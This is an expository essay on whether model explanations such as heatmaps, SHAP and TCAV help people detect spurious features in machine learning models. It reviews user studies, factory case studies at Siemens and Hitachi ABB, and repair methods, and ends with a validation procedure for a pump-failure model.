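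Such close agreement suggests that misleading words such as "Posting" and "Host" were obvious to anyone with a rough idea of the two subjects. Ribeiro and colleagues also ran simulations in which a program played the user, and they assumed it would recognise every misleading feature in an explanation. A maintenance engineer who reads "second temperature probe: present" may not recognise the problem so easily, because the engineer would have to know that technicians attach these probes to pumps that already sound wrong.

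### Flaws that nobody had mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this harder case, in which the user does not know what to look for. They planted flaws in image models by altering the training data. For a model that estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, they added a hospital tag to every training image in the pre-puberty class. In other versions, they added a pair of vertical stripes or blurred the background. They repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

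To confirm that a model had learned to rely on the planted signal, they calculated its spurious score. They took images that did not contain the signal and that the model did not assign to the marked class. They then added the signal to these images and ran the model again:

spurious score = share of these images that the model now assigns to the marked class

They counted a model as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. The pump model that raises an alarm whenever there is a second probe would score 1, because adding a second probe to the record of any pump without one triggers the alarm. Computing the score doesn't require an explanation method, but someone has to know which signal to add.

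The researchers then compared heatmaps from flawed and normal models, using a standard measure of how similar two images look. They treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They made three comparisons:

| Measure | What it compares | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The flawed model's heatmap for an image with the signal, and an ideal heatmap that highlights only the signal | The heatmap reveals the flaw |
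| Cause for concern | The flawed and normal models' heatmaps for images without the signal | Nothing in the heatmap warns the user |
| False alarm | The flawed and normal models' heatmaps for images with the signal | A normal model looks flawed |

These are the average results for the hand X-rays:

| Heatmap method | Known signal (tag) | Cause for concern (tag) | False alarm (tag) | Known signal (blur) |
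|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

When the tag was in the image, the flawed model's heatmaps highlighted it fairly well. They barely revealed the blur, which has no clear outline. Heatmaps from normal models also tended to highlight the tag, so they could lead a user to reject a sound model. Guided Backpropagation was the best at showing the tag but also the most prone to false alarms, which fits its tendency to trace outlines regardless of what the model has learned.

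Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second measure that heatmaps give no warning if the user sees only images without the tag. However, three of the four values are below 0.4, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the heatmaps of the two models did differ. The conclusion is still plausible, because a company usually has no normal model to compare the flawed one with. Interpreting these values properly would also require knowing how much the heatmaps of two normal models differ from each other.

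The researchers then tested people directly. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, and asked how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Some participants saw only predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The first was SmoothGrad heatmaps, and the second was a list of the training images that had influenced the prediction most. The third was TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept someone has chosen in advance, such as floppy ears or a tag. These are the median ratings:

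| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV tended to reject the flawed model. According to Adebayo and colleagues, none of the methods was effective without a warning, but the median ratings are slightly more favourable to explanations. Without a warning, the flawed model's median rating was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 among people who saw any of the explanations. The normal model's median stayed at 4 with SmoothGrad and TCAV, so these two methods made people more doubtful about the flawed model specifically. But a rating of 3 is in the middle of the scale and would probably not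 stop a deployment.

Even simple models can be hard for people to check. Adebayo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which participants struggled to find the mistakes of linear models that predicted house prices, even though they could see the coefficients.

### Information that people may not see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) respond to this study by arguing that some explanations may be effective after all. They object that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. Heatmaps they generated from pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, where a perfect score is 1.

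They therefore replaced the human user with a classifier. For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal models. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to tell whether the model being explained was flawed, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

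On a dataset of simple flat shapes, the classifier was right 71% to 89% of the time, depending on the signal and the kind of explanation. On a dataset of three-dimensional shapes, it was right 57% to 100% of the time, and at least 98% of the time when it used heatmaps from Integrated Gradients. With those heatmaps, it identified flawed models almost as reliably when the image contained neither the planted signal nor a shape from the affected class. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in such heatmaps that would have alerted a person. They conclude that explanations contain a lot of information about spurious features, often in a form that people cannot perceive.

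The experiment had no human participants, so the last point is the researchers' own judgement. The classifier had a large advantage over a real user because it learned from 140 models that the researchers had labelled as flawed or normal. It was also tested on the same planted signal. A company that could label 70 pump models as relying on the second probe would already know about the probe. The results show that a flaw can leave traces in an explanation, but they do not give a company a way to find a flaw it has never seen.

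Professional users can also misread explanations meant for them. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more. The participants used either SHAP or the plots of a generalised additive model, an interpretable model that adds up one curve per feature. The researchers concluded that data scientists over-trusted and misused both tools, and that few participants could accurately describe what the plots showed.

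### Why more trust is not better judgement

Many studies of explanations measure how much people trust a system, usually with a questionnaire. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 such studies from 2017 to 2024 and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. They call this moderate in the abstract but weak in the text, the usual term for a correlation of this size. Squaring it gives 0.04, so differences in explainability would account for about 4% of the variation in trust.

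The average also combines very different results. By the paper's estimate, about 78% of the variation between the studies reflects real differences rather than chance. The studies covered many kinds of systems, users and explanations, so the average of 0.20 is a poor guide to what would happen in any particular factory.

Even a strong correlation would not show that explanations help people judge a model. Suppose engineers rate their trust in two pump models, a sound one and the one that relies on the second probe, and give both a 3 out of 5. After reading plausible explanations, they give both a 4. They trust both models more but are no better at telling them apart, and they are now more likely to deploy the bad one. In the wolf experiment, explanations helped by reducing trust, a result that would count against explanations in a meta-analysis of trust.

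Atf and Lewis make a related distinction between trust, which is a person's attitude, and trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. They cite a project in Vienna in which residents used a tool that showed their carbon footprint. Detailed breakdowns of the calculation had little effect on the residents, who trusted the tool mainly because researchers had built it rather than a for-profit company. That may be a sensible reason to trust the tool's makers, but it is not evidence that the calculation was right.

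Atf and Lewis also describe an experiment on claims about COVID-19, in which explanations raised trust in a model's predictions more for false claims than for true ones. They see a risk that explanations could lead people to rely on incorrect information. But if the model had correctly labelled those claims as false, people were right to trust it more. To tell whether the extra trust was justified, we would need to look separately at cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong.

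### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

A person working with an AI system can err by accepting a wrong prediction, which is over-reliance, or by overruling a correct one. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) measured both mistakes at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland.

Factory workers who knew the products had 35 minutes to inspect photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had defects such as missing or wrong components. An AI system gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100, and the workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong. The researchers randomly assigned the workers to see either the score alone or the score and a heatmap of the areas where the board appeared to differ from a faultless one. The analysis covers 48 of the 56 workers, excluding six who ran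 out of time and two who approved every board.

Workers with heatmaps had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on sound and defective boards) of 96.3%, compared with 88.6% for workers with only the score. The difference was 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Workers with heatmaps detected 93.0% of the defects, compared with 82.0% for workers with only the score. Both groups took about five seconds per board.

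The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. The published averages correspond to roughly these numbers of mistakes:

| Who decided | Defective boards missed, of 28 | Sound boards rejected, of 172 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 2 | 3 |
| Workers with the score | 5 | 8 |
| Workers with the score and heatmap | 2 | 1 |

Workers who saw only a score did considerably worse than if they had followed the AI. Those who saw heatmaps did slightly better than the AI. The researchers had not told the workers how accurate the AI was, and that information alone might have improved the results of the group without heatmaps.

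In a second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with a score or with a score and a heatmap. Their balanced accuracy was 79.1% with the score and 83.8% with the heatmap. Both groups detected 90.4% of the lesions, so the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The two experiments differ most in what people did when the AI was wrong:

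| Group | Correct predictions followed | Wrong predictions overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% |
| Workers, score and heatmap | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 82.1% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps helped the factory workers both accept the AI's correct predictions and overrule its wrong ones. The radiologists with heatmaps agreed with the AI more often when it was right, but also when it was wrong, which is consistent with over-reliance. The share of wrong predictions they overruled was 50.8%, compared with 57.7% without heatmaps, but the paper reports no significance test for this difference, and it may be due to chance. The AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five images in each experiment, so the figures for overruled predictions depend heavily on those few images.

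The difference between the experiments may also come from their tasks. Once a heatmap draws attention to a corner of a circuit board, a worker can see whether a component is missing. A radiologist who looks at a highlighted patch of an X-ray may still be unsure whether it shows a lesion.

In the factory, the heatmap may therefore have helped mainly by showing workers where to look. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board experiment with people from Mechanical Turk, who lacked the workers' knowledge, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as for the workers. So the improvement probably didn't come mainly from experts comparing the AI's reasoning with their own knowledge, as Senoner and colleagues suggest it did.

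A maintenance engineer often cannot check an alarm in this way. A feature attribution may point to bearing temperature, but the engineer cannot see inside the bearing without stopping the pump. The Siemens result is strong evidence that heatmaps help people judge a model in visual inspection, but much weaker evidence that lists of feature scores help.

The experiment also did not ask workers to judge whether the AI was sound. Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier study in which participants saw explanations from both systematically biased models and a proper one. Explanations improved accuracy by only 1.5 points in that study, and Senoner and colleagues suggest that the biased models may have reduced participants' trust. Companies do not know beforehand whether their model is biased. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of medical studies, reports both positive and negative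 effects of explanations and of information about uncertainty.

### Finding faulty machines in a chip factory

Explanations can also be useful when nobody is trying to judge the model. In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) used them to look for the causes of defective transistor chips at Hitachi ABB in Lenzburg, Switzerland. Production involved 200 processes. For each of 1,197 past batches, the company had 3,614 measurements and the yield, the share of chips that passed the final test.

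The researchers trained a boosted-tree model to predict the yield from the measurements and calculated SHAP values for every batch. They then added up the scores of the measurements that belonged to the same process:

importance of a process = Σ over its measurements of the average absolute SHAP value

An implantation process scored highest, at 4.18, followed by an etching process at 2.30, while 159 of the 200 processes scored below 0.1. The engineers could not change the measurements directly, but they could choose which machine carried out each process. The researchers therefore averaged the SHAP values over each machine's batches and, for each of the two processes, recommended the machine with the highest average.

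Hitachi ABB tested the recommendations on a new batch of 24 wafers. It divided them into four groups of six and treated all of them identically except in these two processes. For confidentiality, the company rescaled the yields so that the worst past batch had 0 and the best had 100:

| Implantation machine | Etching machine | Rescaled yield |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | Worst | 38.2 |
| Recommended | Worst | 50.6 |
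| Worst | Recommended | 85.7 |
| Recommended | Recommended | 86.0 |

The difference of 47.8 points between the first and last groups exaggerates the benefit, because it compares the machines with the lowest SHAP averages to the recommended ones. Most past batches had done better than 38.2. Compared with the average past batch, the last group had 21.7% less yield loss. A factory that had been scrapping 10% of its chips, for example, would scrap about 7.8% after such a reduction.

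Engineers later suggested physical causes. The worse implantation machines were prone to particles that damaged the chips, and one type of etching machine scratched the wafers while loading them. Better implantation cannot save a chip that is already scratched, which is why the combined effect of the two improvements was not the sum of their separate effects.

The experiment also shows how one can misread the importance scores. Implantation had the higher score, but changing the etching machine improved the yield far more. According to Senoner and colleagues, the factory had used the bad implantation machines more often, so they accounted for more of the variation across past batches. The score did not measure how much changing the machine would improve a single batch's yield.

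It is less clear how much of the success was due to SHAP. The experiment compared machines, and no group of wafers followed recommendations from another method. The researchers did try a linear method on the same data. It picked out a measurement from implantation but nothing from etching, so it would have missed the more damaging fault. A table of average yields by machine might have revealed that fault. Among the 240 batches held out of training, those that went through both recommended machines had yields 22.7 points higher than the rest.

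The company then applied the method to another chip and changed two etching processes. Yield loss was 51.3% lower in July and August 2020 than from February to June. The comparison had no control group, so other changes at the factory may have contributed to the drop. Still, the company's usual tools, which relied on correlations and expert knowledge, had not identified these two processes.

*AI Explainability 360* (2021), which describes a software toolkit for explanations, reports a similar case. A chip manufacturer wanted to predict quality during etching with a decision tree that its engineers could read. The toolkit's developers raised the tree's performance by about 13% by using an accurate neural network to train it. The most important features included certain pressures, acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. After an engineer started controlling some of these more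 tightly, the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. The paper mentions no comparison group, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment at Hitachi ABB.

In both factories, the explanations gave people ideas about the production process that they could test. A wrong idea at Hitachi ABB would have wasted some wafers, but the experiment would have exposed it. A team that approves a model because its top features look reasonable has no such experiment to reveal a mistake.

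### Explanations written by a language model

*Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (Bayer, Lohr and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to make explanations easier for factory staff to understand. In its example, a robot places screws into holes at various angles, and models predict whether it will succeed. A knowledge graph, which is a database of linked statements, stores facts about the tasks, models and data, along with results such as Shapley values. A language model, GPT-4o, searches this graph step by step and answers questions in ordinary language.

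Twenty people with professional experience in AI rated eight answers intended for factory workers and eight intended for developers. They used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate whether the answers were helpful and understandable, well structured, and of suitable length. Most ratings were in the middle or upper part of the scale. Ratings varied more for the answers for workers, some of which used unexplained technical terms. Participants wanted a short summary before the details.

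Bayer and colleagues checked beforehand that the answers were factually correct, so the ratings concern only their presentation. They did not specifically recruit factory workers, and participants did not have to accept or overrule predictions. The researchers say such explanations support better decisions in manufacturing, but the study did not measure decisions.

The system did less well in a separate test with 24 difficult questions. When asked which task was easier, it chose picking up screws over placing them without asking what "easier" meant. One of its reasons was that the database listed no models for picking up screws, which might suggest a simpler task. The lack of models could equally mean that nobody had built one for that task yet. If an experiment like the one at Siemens included some answers like this among the correct ones, it could show whether workers notice the difference.

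## What can establish reliance on the right features?

An explanation can give a team something to test, as the SHAP values did at Hitachi ABB, where the company changed machines and measured the yield. A team can check a model in the same way, by changing a suspected feature and seeing what happens to the predictions.

Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019) argue in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* that explanations help people understand a model, while tests give them grounds to trust it. Their example is a boosted-tree model that predicts which credit card customers will default. Shapley values showed that it relied heavily on the customer's latest repayment status. This is a sensible feature, and a loan officer who saw it ranked first might have approved the model. But the model often failed to predict default by customers who had recently paid on time,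 and on-time payment by customers who had recently paid late. Hall and colleagues call the model explainable but probably not trustworthy. By contrast, financial companies trusted neural networks to detect fraud years before anyone could explain them, because the networks performed well.

### Changing one feature and running the model again

The most direct way to test whether a model depends on a feature is to change that feature, hold the others fixed and record the output. Suppose a company uses one model to decide pump alarms at two plants, North and South, with the site code as a feature. A data scientist runs the model on 1,000 past records, 500 from each plant, then swaps the site codes and runs it again. The alarm decision changes in 180 records. Of these, 130 North records gain an alarm and 50 South records lose one.

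Nothing else differed between the two runs, so the model depends on the code. The data scientist did not have to divide credit among features and needed only 2,000 model runs, far fewer than KernelSHAP can take for one explanation.

If no alarm had changed, the result would have been harder to interpret. The scores might have moved without crossing the alarm threshold, so the data scientist should record them too. Other features might also identify the plant, as the code does. Suppose each plant uses its own brand of sensor and its own oil, and the model's score depends on which plant at least two of the three features indicate. Changing any one of the three would have no effect, so the data scientist would have to change two together.

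Swapping plant codes can also produce records that no real pump would have. Suppose South's pumps run at much higher pressure, and only 600 of the 1,000 records have readings that could come from either plant. If 70 of the 180 changes are among those 600, they show how the model responds to the code in realistic cases. The other 110 still prove that the model depends on the code, but it had no training cases like them, so they are a poor guide to how it will behave in use.

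For a feature with many possible values, such as vibration, trying one new value is not enough. Bilodeau and colleagues, whose impossibility theorem limits what SHAP and Integrated Gradients can show about small changes, prove that repeated queries can answer the question. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature. If it shifts by at least ε somewhere in a range of width δ, it must also shift somewhat at neighbouring values, so a random query has a fair chance of landing on one. The probability that n random queries detect the shift is at least

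1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If the vibration range is 2 mm/s, the failure score shifts by 0.05 and L is 0.5 per mm/s, each query has a 10% chance of detecting the shift, and 22 queries give a 90% chance. The test never produces false positives. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 queries to detect whether a model responds to a watermark covering ten pixels, with a detection rate above 90%.

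Boosted trees have no such L, because their output jumps at thresholds. But a data scientist with access to the trees can list every vibration threshold and, for a given pump, try one value in each gap. This covers every output that changing vibration alone could produce.

Bilodeau and colleagues call this task spurious feature identification, but the queries detect only dependence, whether or not the feature is spurious.

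### Deciding whether the dependence is legitimate

The 180 changed alarms do not show whether the model should use the site code, because two different situations could produce them. South may pump seawater, which corrodes the seals and makes strong vibration a more serious warning there than at North. Or South's technicians may log scheduled replacements as failures, in which case the model has learned how the technicians keep records. An engineer could investigate by reading the log entries and opening some of South's pumps.

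Records from a new site would also help. Suppose a third plant pumps seawater but logs only real failures. If its pumps fail at the same vibration levels as South's, corrosion is the more likely reason. The team could then replace the site code with a feature for seawater, which would also work at plants the model has never seen. If the pumps fail at the same levels as North's, South's log is probably the reason. One extra plant is weak evidence, because it will also differ from the other two in ways unrelated to water.

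Even a real association can be the wrong basis for a decision. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, describe a model meant to prioritize pneumonia patients for treatment. It had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. These patients had done better because hospitals had given them better care. More data from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern. Recognizing that using the model could deprive these patients of the care that had kept them safe required medical knowledge.

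### Adding or removing an artefact

With images, a team can paste a suspected artefact into test pictures or take it out. Kauffmann and colleagues did this with pretrained image models, which convert pictures into lists of numbers for other classifiers to use. One of them, CLIP, had learned from pictures and their captions. An explanation indicated that CLIP represented two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the corner. The researchers trained classifiers for eight kinds of truck on top of several models, then inserted a logo into every test image:

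| Model | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, logo on every image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Ordinary supervised network | 83.8% | 83.2% |

The explanations for SimCLR and Barlow Twins had highlighted the truck itself, so the test agreed with the explanations for all three pretrained models. The 4.5-point drop for CLIP is evidence that the model depends on logos, but the drop does not predict the error rate in use, where only some trucks carry a logo.

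Ross and colleagues tested which features a neural network relied on by removing some of them. They joined two unrelated tables, one with 4 measurements of iris flowers and the other with 30 measurements of breast tumours, so that the species of the flower matched the diagnosis. The network classified 92% of test cases correctly on average, but its accuracy fell to 81% when the flower measurements were removed from the test cases, so it had come to depend on them. LIME had identified only a tumour measurement as important, so a team that trusted LIME here would have missed this dependence. Plain gradients revealed it.

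Unrealistic inputs are a bigger problem with images than with tables. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, note that altering a few pixels can turn a photograph into one that would never occur in nature, while many tabular problems are much less sensitive to small changes. A model might react to the sharp edge of a pasted logo, or to the grey rectangle that covers a deleted one. As a control, the team can paste a meaningless patch of the same size in the same place. If the predictions change just as much, the test has not shown that the logo matters.

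### New data and retraining

A test on another site, machine or period uses only real cases, so it avoids impossible combinations. It also measures whether the predictions are right, which is what the company cares about. But many things change at once. If the pump model fails at a third plant, the cause could be the site code, an unfamiliar type of pump or a badly calibrated sensor, and the team would need direct queries to narrow it down. If the model succeeds, it may still depend on a spurious feature that also works at that plant.

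Delzer and Bender show how much a network's measured accuracy depends on the data used to evaluate it. They trained a network to recognise cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, whose equipment gave the images a pink or purple cast. In their training and validation data, 98% of the healthy samples came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous ones from the other. The network classified 99.0% of the validation images correctly, but only 55.3% of the images in a test set with equal numbers of each combination of hospital and diagnosis.

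Retraining without a suspected feature measures how much accuracy the company would lose by dropping it. If the loss is small at both the old sites and a new one, the company has little reason to keep the feature. But, as with the Remove and Retrain test, a small loss does not prove that the original model ignored the feature, because the retrained model may rely on a substitute. For example, if outlet pressure reveals which plant a pump belongs to, a model without the site code can still treat the two plants differently. The team can check for this by training a small model to predict the site from the remaining features.

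Ross and colleagues propose a systematic search for alternative models. They train a model, find the inputs with the largest gradients, train a second model that they penalise for using those inputs, and repeat. On the flower and tumour data, the first model relied on the flower measurements. Later models did worse in training but better on test cases without those measurements. An expert can then choose among models that reach similar accuracy in different ways. The search does not always produce good candidates, however. On newsgroup posts, test accuracy was unstable from one model to the next.

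### Repairing the model

With tabular data, the simplest repair is to delete the feature and retrain. This fails if other features carry the same information, and it does harm if the feature corrected another one, as ambient temperature did in the thermometer example.

An artefact in an image has no column to delete. Ross and colleagues therefore let people mark the inputs that should not matter, and add a penalty during training:

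loss = prediction error + λ₁ × Σ (A × gradient)² + λ₂ × Σ weight²

A is 1 for each marked input and 0 for the rest. The last term is standard and keeps the weights small. The network can lower its loss only by finding a rule that does not respond to the marked inputs.

One test of the penalty used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly, but only 55% of the test images. When the squares were marked so that the penalty applied to them, test accuracy was about 96%, the same as for this type of network on ordinary digits.

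Marking images need not take long. In a simpler task, marking 50 images, or 0.2% of the data, was enough to make the network switch to another rule, provided that every training batch included some of them. Choosing λ₁ is harder, because ordinary validation images contain the same misleading squares. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction error. If λ₁ is far too large, the network does no better than guessing. The method also requires gradients, so it does not work for boosted trees.

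Experts can also give feedback on altered images. In counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a program makes a small, realistic change to each image to reverse the model's prediction. An expert then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If the program has only turned healthy pink tissue purple, the expert keeps the label "healthy", and the altered image goes into the training data as a rare example of healthy purple tissue. The expert does not need to know the spurious feature beforehand. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), which presents the method, reports that it outperformed the alternatives on five datasets.

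Kauffmann and colleagues used pruning, which removes the part of a model that responds to the irrelevant signal. In an early layer of CLIP, they deleted the feature maps that responded most to text. They also blurred the images before feeding them to the product inspection models that had depended on fine detail.

| Model and measure | Original conditions, before → after repair | Changed conditions, before → after repair |
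|---|---|---|
| CLIP on trucks, accuracy | 85.0% → 85.2% | 80.5% → 85.0% (logo added) |
| Distance-based defect detector, F1 | 0.92 → 0.94 | 0.80 → 0.93 (new resizing) |
| PatchCore defect detector, F1 | 0.92 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.96 (new resizing) |

All three models improved even under the original conditions, but the researchers tested each repair against the very change it was meant to withstand. The same repairs could do harm elsewhere, since a system that reads labels needs to respond to text, and blurring might hide a hairline crack.

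### Repairs that failed or cost accuracy

In 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five repair methods under difficult but realistic conditions. For most datasets they used only 800 training images, with eight in each rare group, such as healthy tissue from the "cancer" hospital. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on a small balanced set. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with large errors. P-ClArC finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies the artefact and removes it, while RR-ClArC penalises the model for responding to that pattern. The fifth method was CFKD, which Bender had helped to develop. A model trained on balanced data played the expert. The table shows the average of the accuracies in the four groups, in per cent:

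| Task and spurious feature | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces, watermark | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Cancer, hospital colour (both classes skewed) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Cancer, hospital colour (one class skewed) | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Ovarian follicles, size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

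CFKD did best in six of the study's nine experiments. But when only the cancer images came mostly from one hospital, neither CFKD nor RR-ClArC helped, and CFKD lowered accuracy in the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%. The feedback came from a model standing in for an expert, and a real expert might have given better or worse feedback.

Repair can also make a model worse at common cases. On simple artificial images with a misleading background, Group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group from 1.8% to 50.3%. The average over the four groups rose only from 51.1% to 61.3%, so accuracy in the two common groups, which had been almost perfect, fell to an average of at most about 72%. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of case occurs in use and how serious each error is.

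All the methods except CFKD require labels showing which images contain the artefact. To avoid labelling by hand, the researchers used SpRAy, a program that groups similar heatmaps. It worked well only for the simplest artefact. In the tissue images, it picked out a black bar instead of the colour cast. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC lowered accuracy on the follicles from 72.5% to 68.8%, whereas with the true labels it raised accuracy to 79.8%.

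Choosing between repaired versions was also unreliable, because most validation sets had only two images from each rare group. A version could be chosen because it got both right by chance. A company with so few rare cases may gain more by collecting others than by trying another repair method.

### Using an interpretable model instead

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build interpretable models for such decisions from the start. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. This argument is a good reason not to rely on a simplified copy of a model, but it does not rule out narrower findings, for example that swapping the site code changes 180 alarms. Still, if the model were a short formula, an engineer could read the weight of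 the site code directly.

Rudin considers it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful features. One example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from trouble tickets, inspections and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team improved performance more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and retraining, and its most accurate models were simple.

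Another example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. A three-rule model using age, sex and prior offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. An algorithm found the rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the search adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Rudin acknowledges that such searches can be hard to compute and need domain experts, and that many organisations lack analysts with the right training. In high-stakes work, Rudin considers the extra effort worthwhile to avoid a flawed model. That seems plausible for a pump whose failure could injure someone, but less so for one that a technician can replace in ten minutes.

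Recent comparisons mostly support the claim about accuracy on tabular data, with exceptions. Much of this work concerns the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a generalised additive model with one curve per feature. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its accuracy as comparable to that of XGBoost and random forests, two standard kinds of tree ensemble. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models are competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets, but lose accuracy where combinations of many features matter. The same paper notes that boosted trees generally beat neural networks on tabular data, so matching boosted trees is the harder test.

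*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison on 16 biomedical and pharmaceutical tasks, in which tree ensembles were only slightly more accurate than interpretable models. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) evaluated 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. The best methods for predicting quantities were EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. A dataset's characteristics helped predict how the methods would rank. The methods designed to produce the smallest models took significantly longer to train. A company can use such results to choose candidate methods, but it has to measure the difference in accuracy on its own data.

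Simple models are harder to use on images and raw signals. A formula with one weight for each pixel or vibration reading would be unreadable even if it worked. It would also be fragile, since a small shift of the camera would apply the weights to the wrong pixels. Rudin and Carlson recommend trying several methods on meaningful features and choosing the simplest if the results are similar, but they accept neural networks for raw data or where the difference in performance is large. Rudin maintains that some forms of interpretability are possible for images without a loss of accuracy. For pumps, a simple model can often use vibration frequencies that an engineer recognises instead of the raw readings.

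A readable formula can still mislead. The inspection model that missed defects after a change of resizing software had a one-line formula, the distance to the nearest defect-free images, which doesn't show that the model relies on fine grain. People can also misread a suppressor's weight in a linear formula. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) reports that additive models of similar accuracy can have noticeably different curves for the same data, for example when predicting demand for rental bikes. An engineer who sees only one of these curves might mistake its shape for a fact about the system being modeled. An interpretable model saves the team much of the work of finding out what the model depends on, but the team still has to ask an engineer whether the dependence makes sense and test the model at a new site.

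### A procedure for the explanation stage

One of Rudin's proposals is that organisations introducing a black-box model should have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This makes a good first step, because the answer may make some of the later work unnecessary. For each step, the team should write down the claim, and the result that would refute it, before running the test. Otherwise it can find a reason to accept almost any result. For the pump model, the procedure could look like this:

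| Step | Claim | Test | Evidence to record | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company needs a black-box model | Train an interpretable model on the same data | Missed failures and false alarms for both models | Plant manager |
| 2 | The model depends on a suspected feature | List suspects from explanations and from engineers, then change them singly and in related groups | Changed alarms and scores, with realistic records counted separately | Data scientist |
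| 3 | The dependence makes sense for this use | Trace how the feature gets its values, including the habits of technicians | A written reason, and the conditions under which it would stop holding | Maintenance engineer |
| 4 | The model works where the company will use it | Test it on sites, machines and periods outside the training data | Errors for each group, with their statistical uncertainty | A reviewer who did not build the model |
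| 5 | A repair has solved the problem | Repeat steps 2 to 4 with cases that played no part in choosing the repair | Results before and after, including for common cases | The engineer and the reviewer |
| 6 | The model is fit for release | Compare the results with limits set in advance | Approved uses, known weaknesses and open questions | Plant manager |
| 7 | The approval is still valid | Repeat steps 2 to 4 after any change to sensors, software or sites | Dated results | A named owner of the model |

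Step 4 is hardest for a company with only one plant or few recorded failures. In that case, the plant manager can approve the model only for the pumps and conditions in the data, or run it alongside the existing maintenance schedule, without acting on its alarms, until enough new failures have occurred to judge it.
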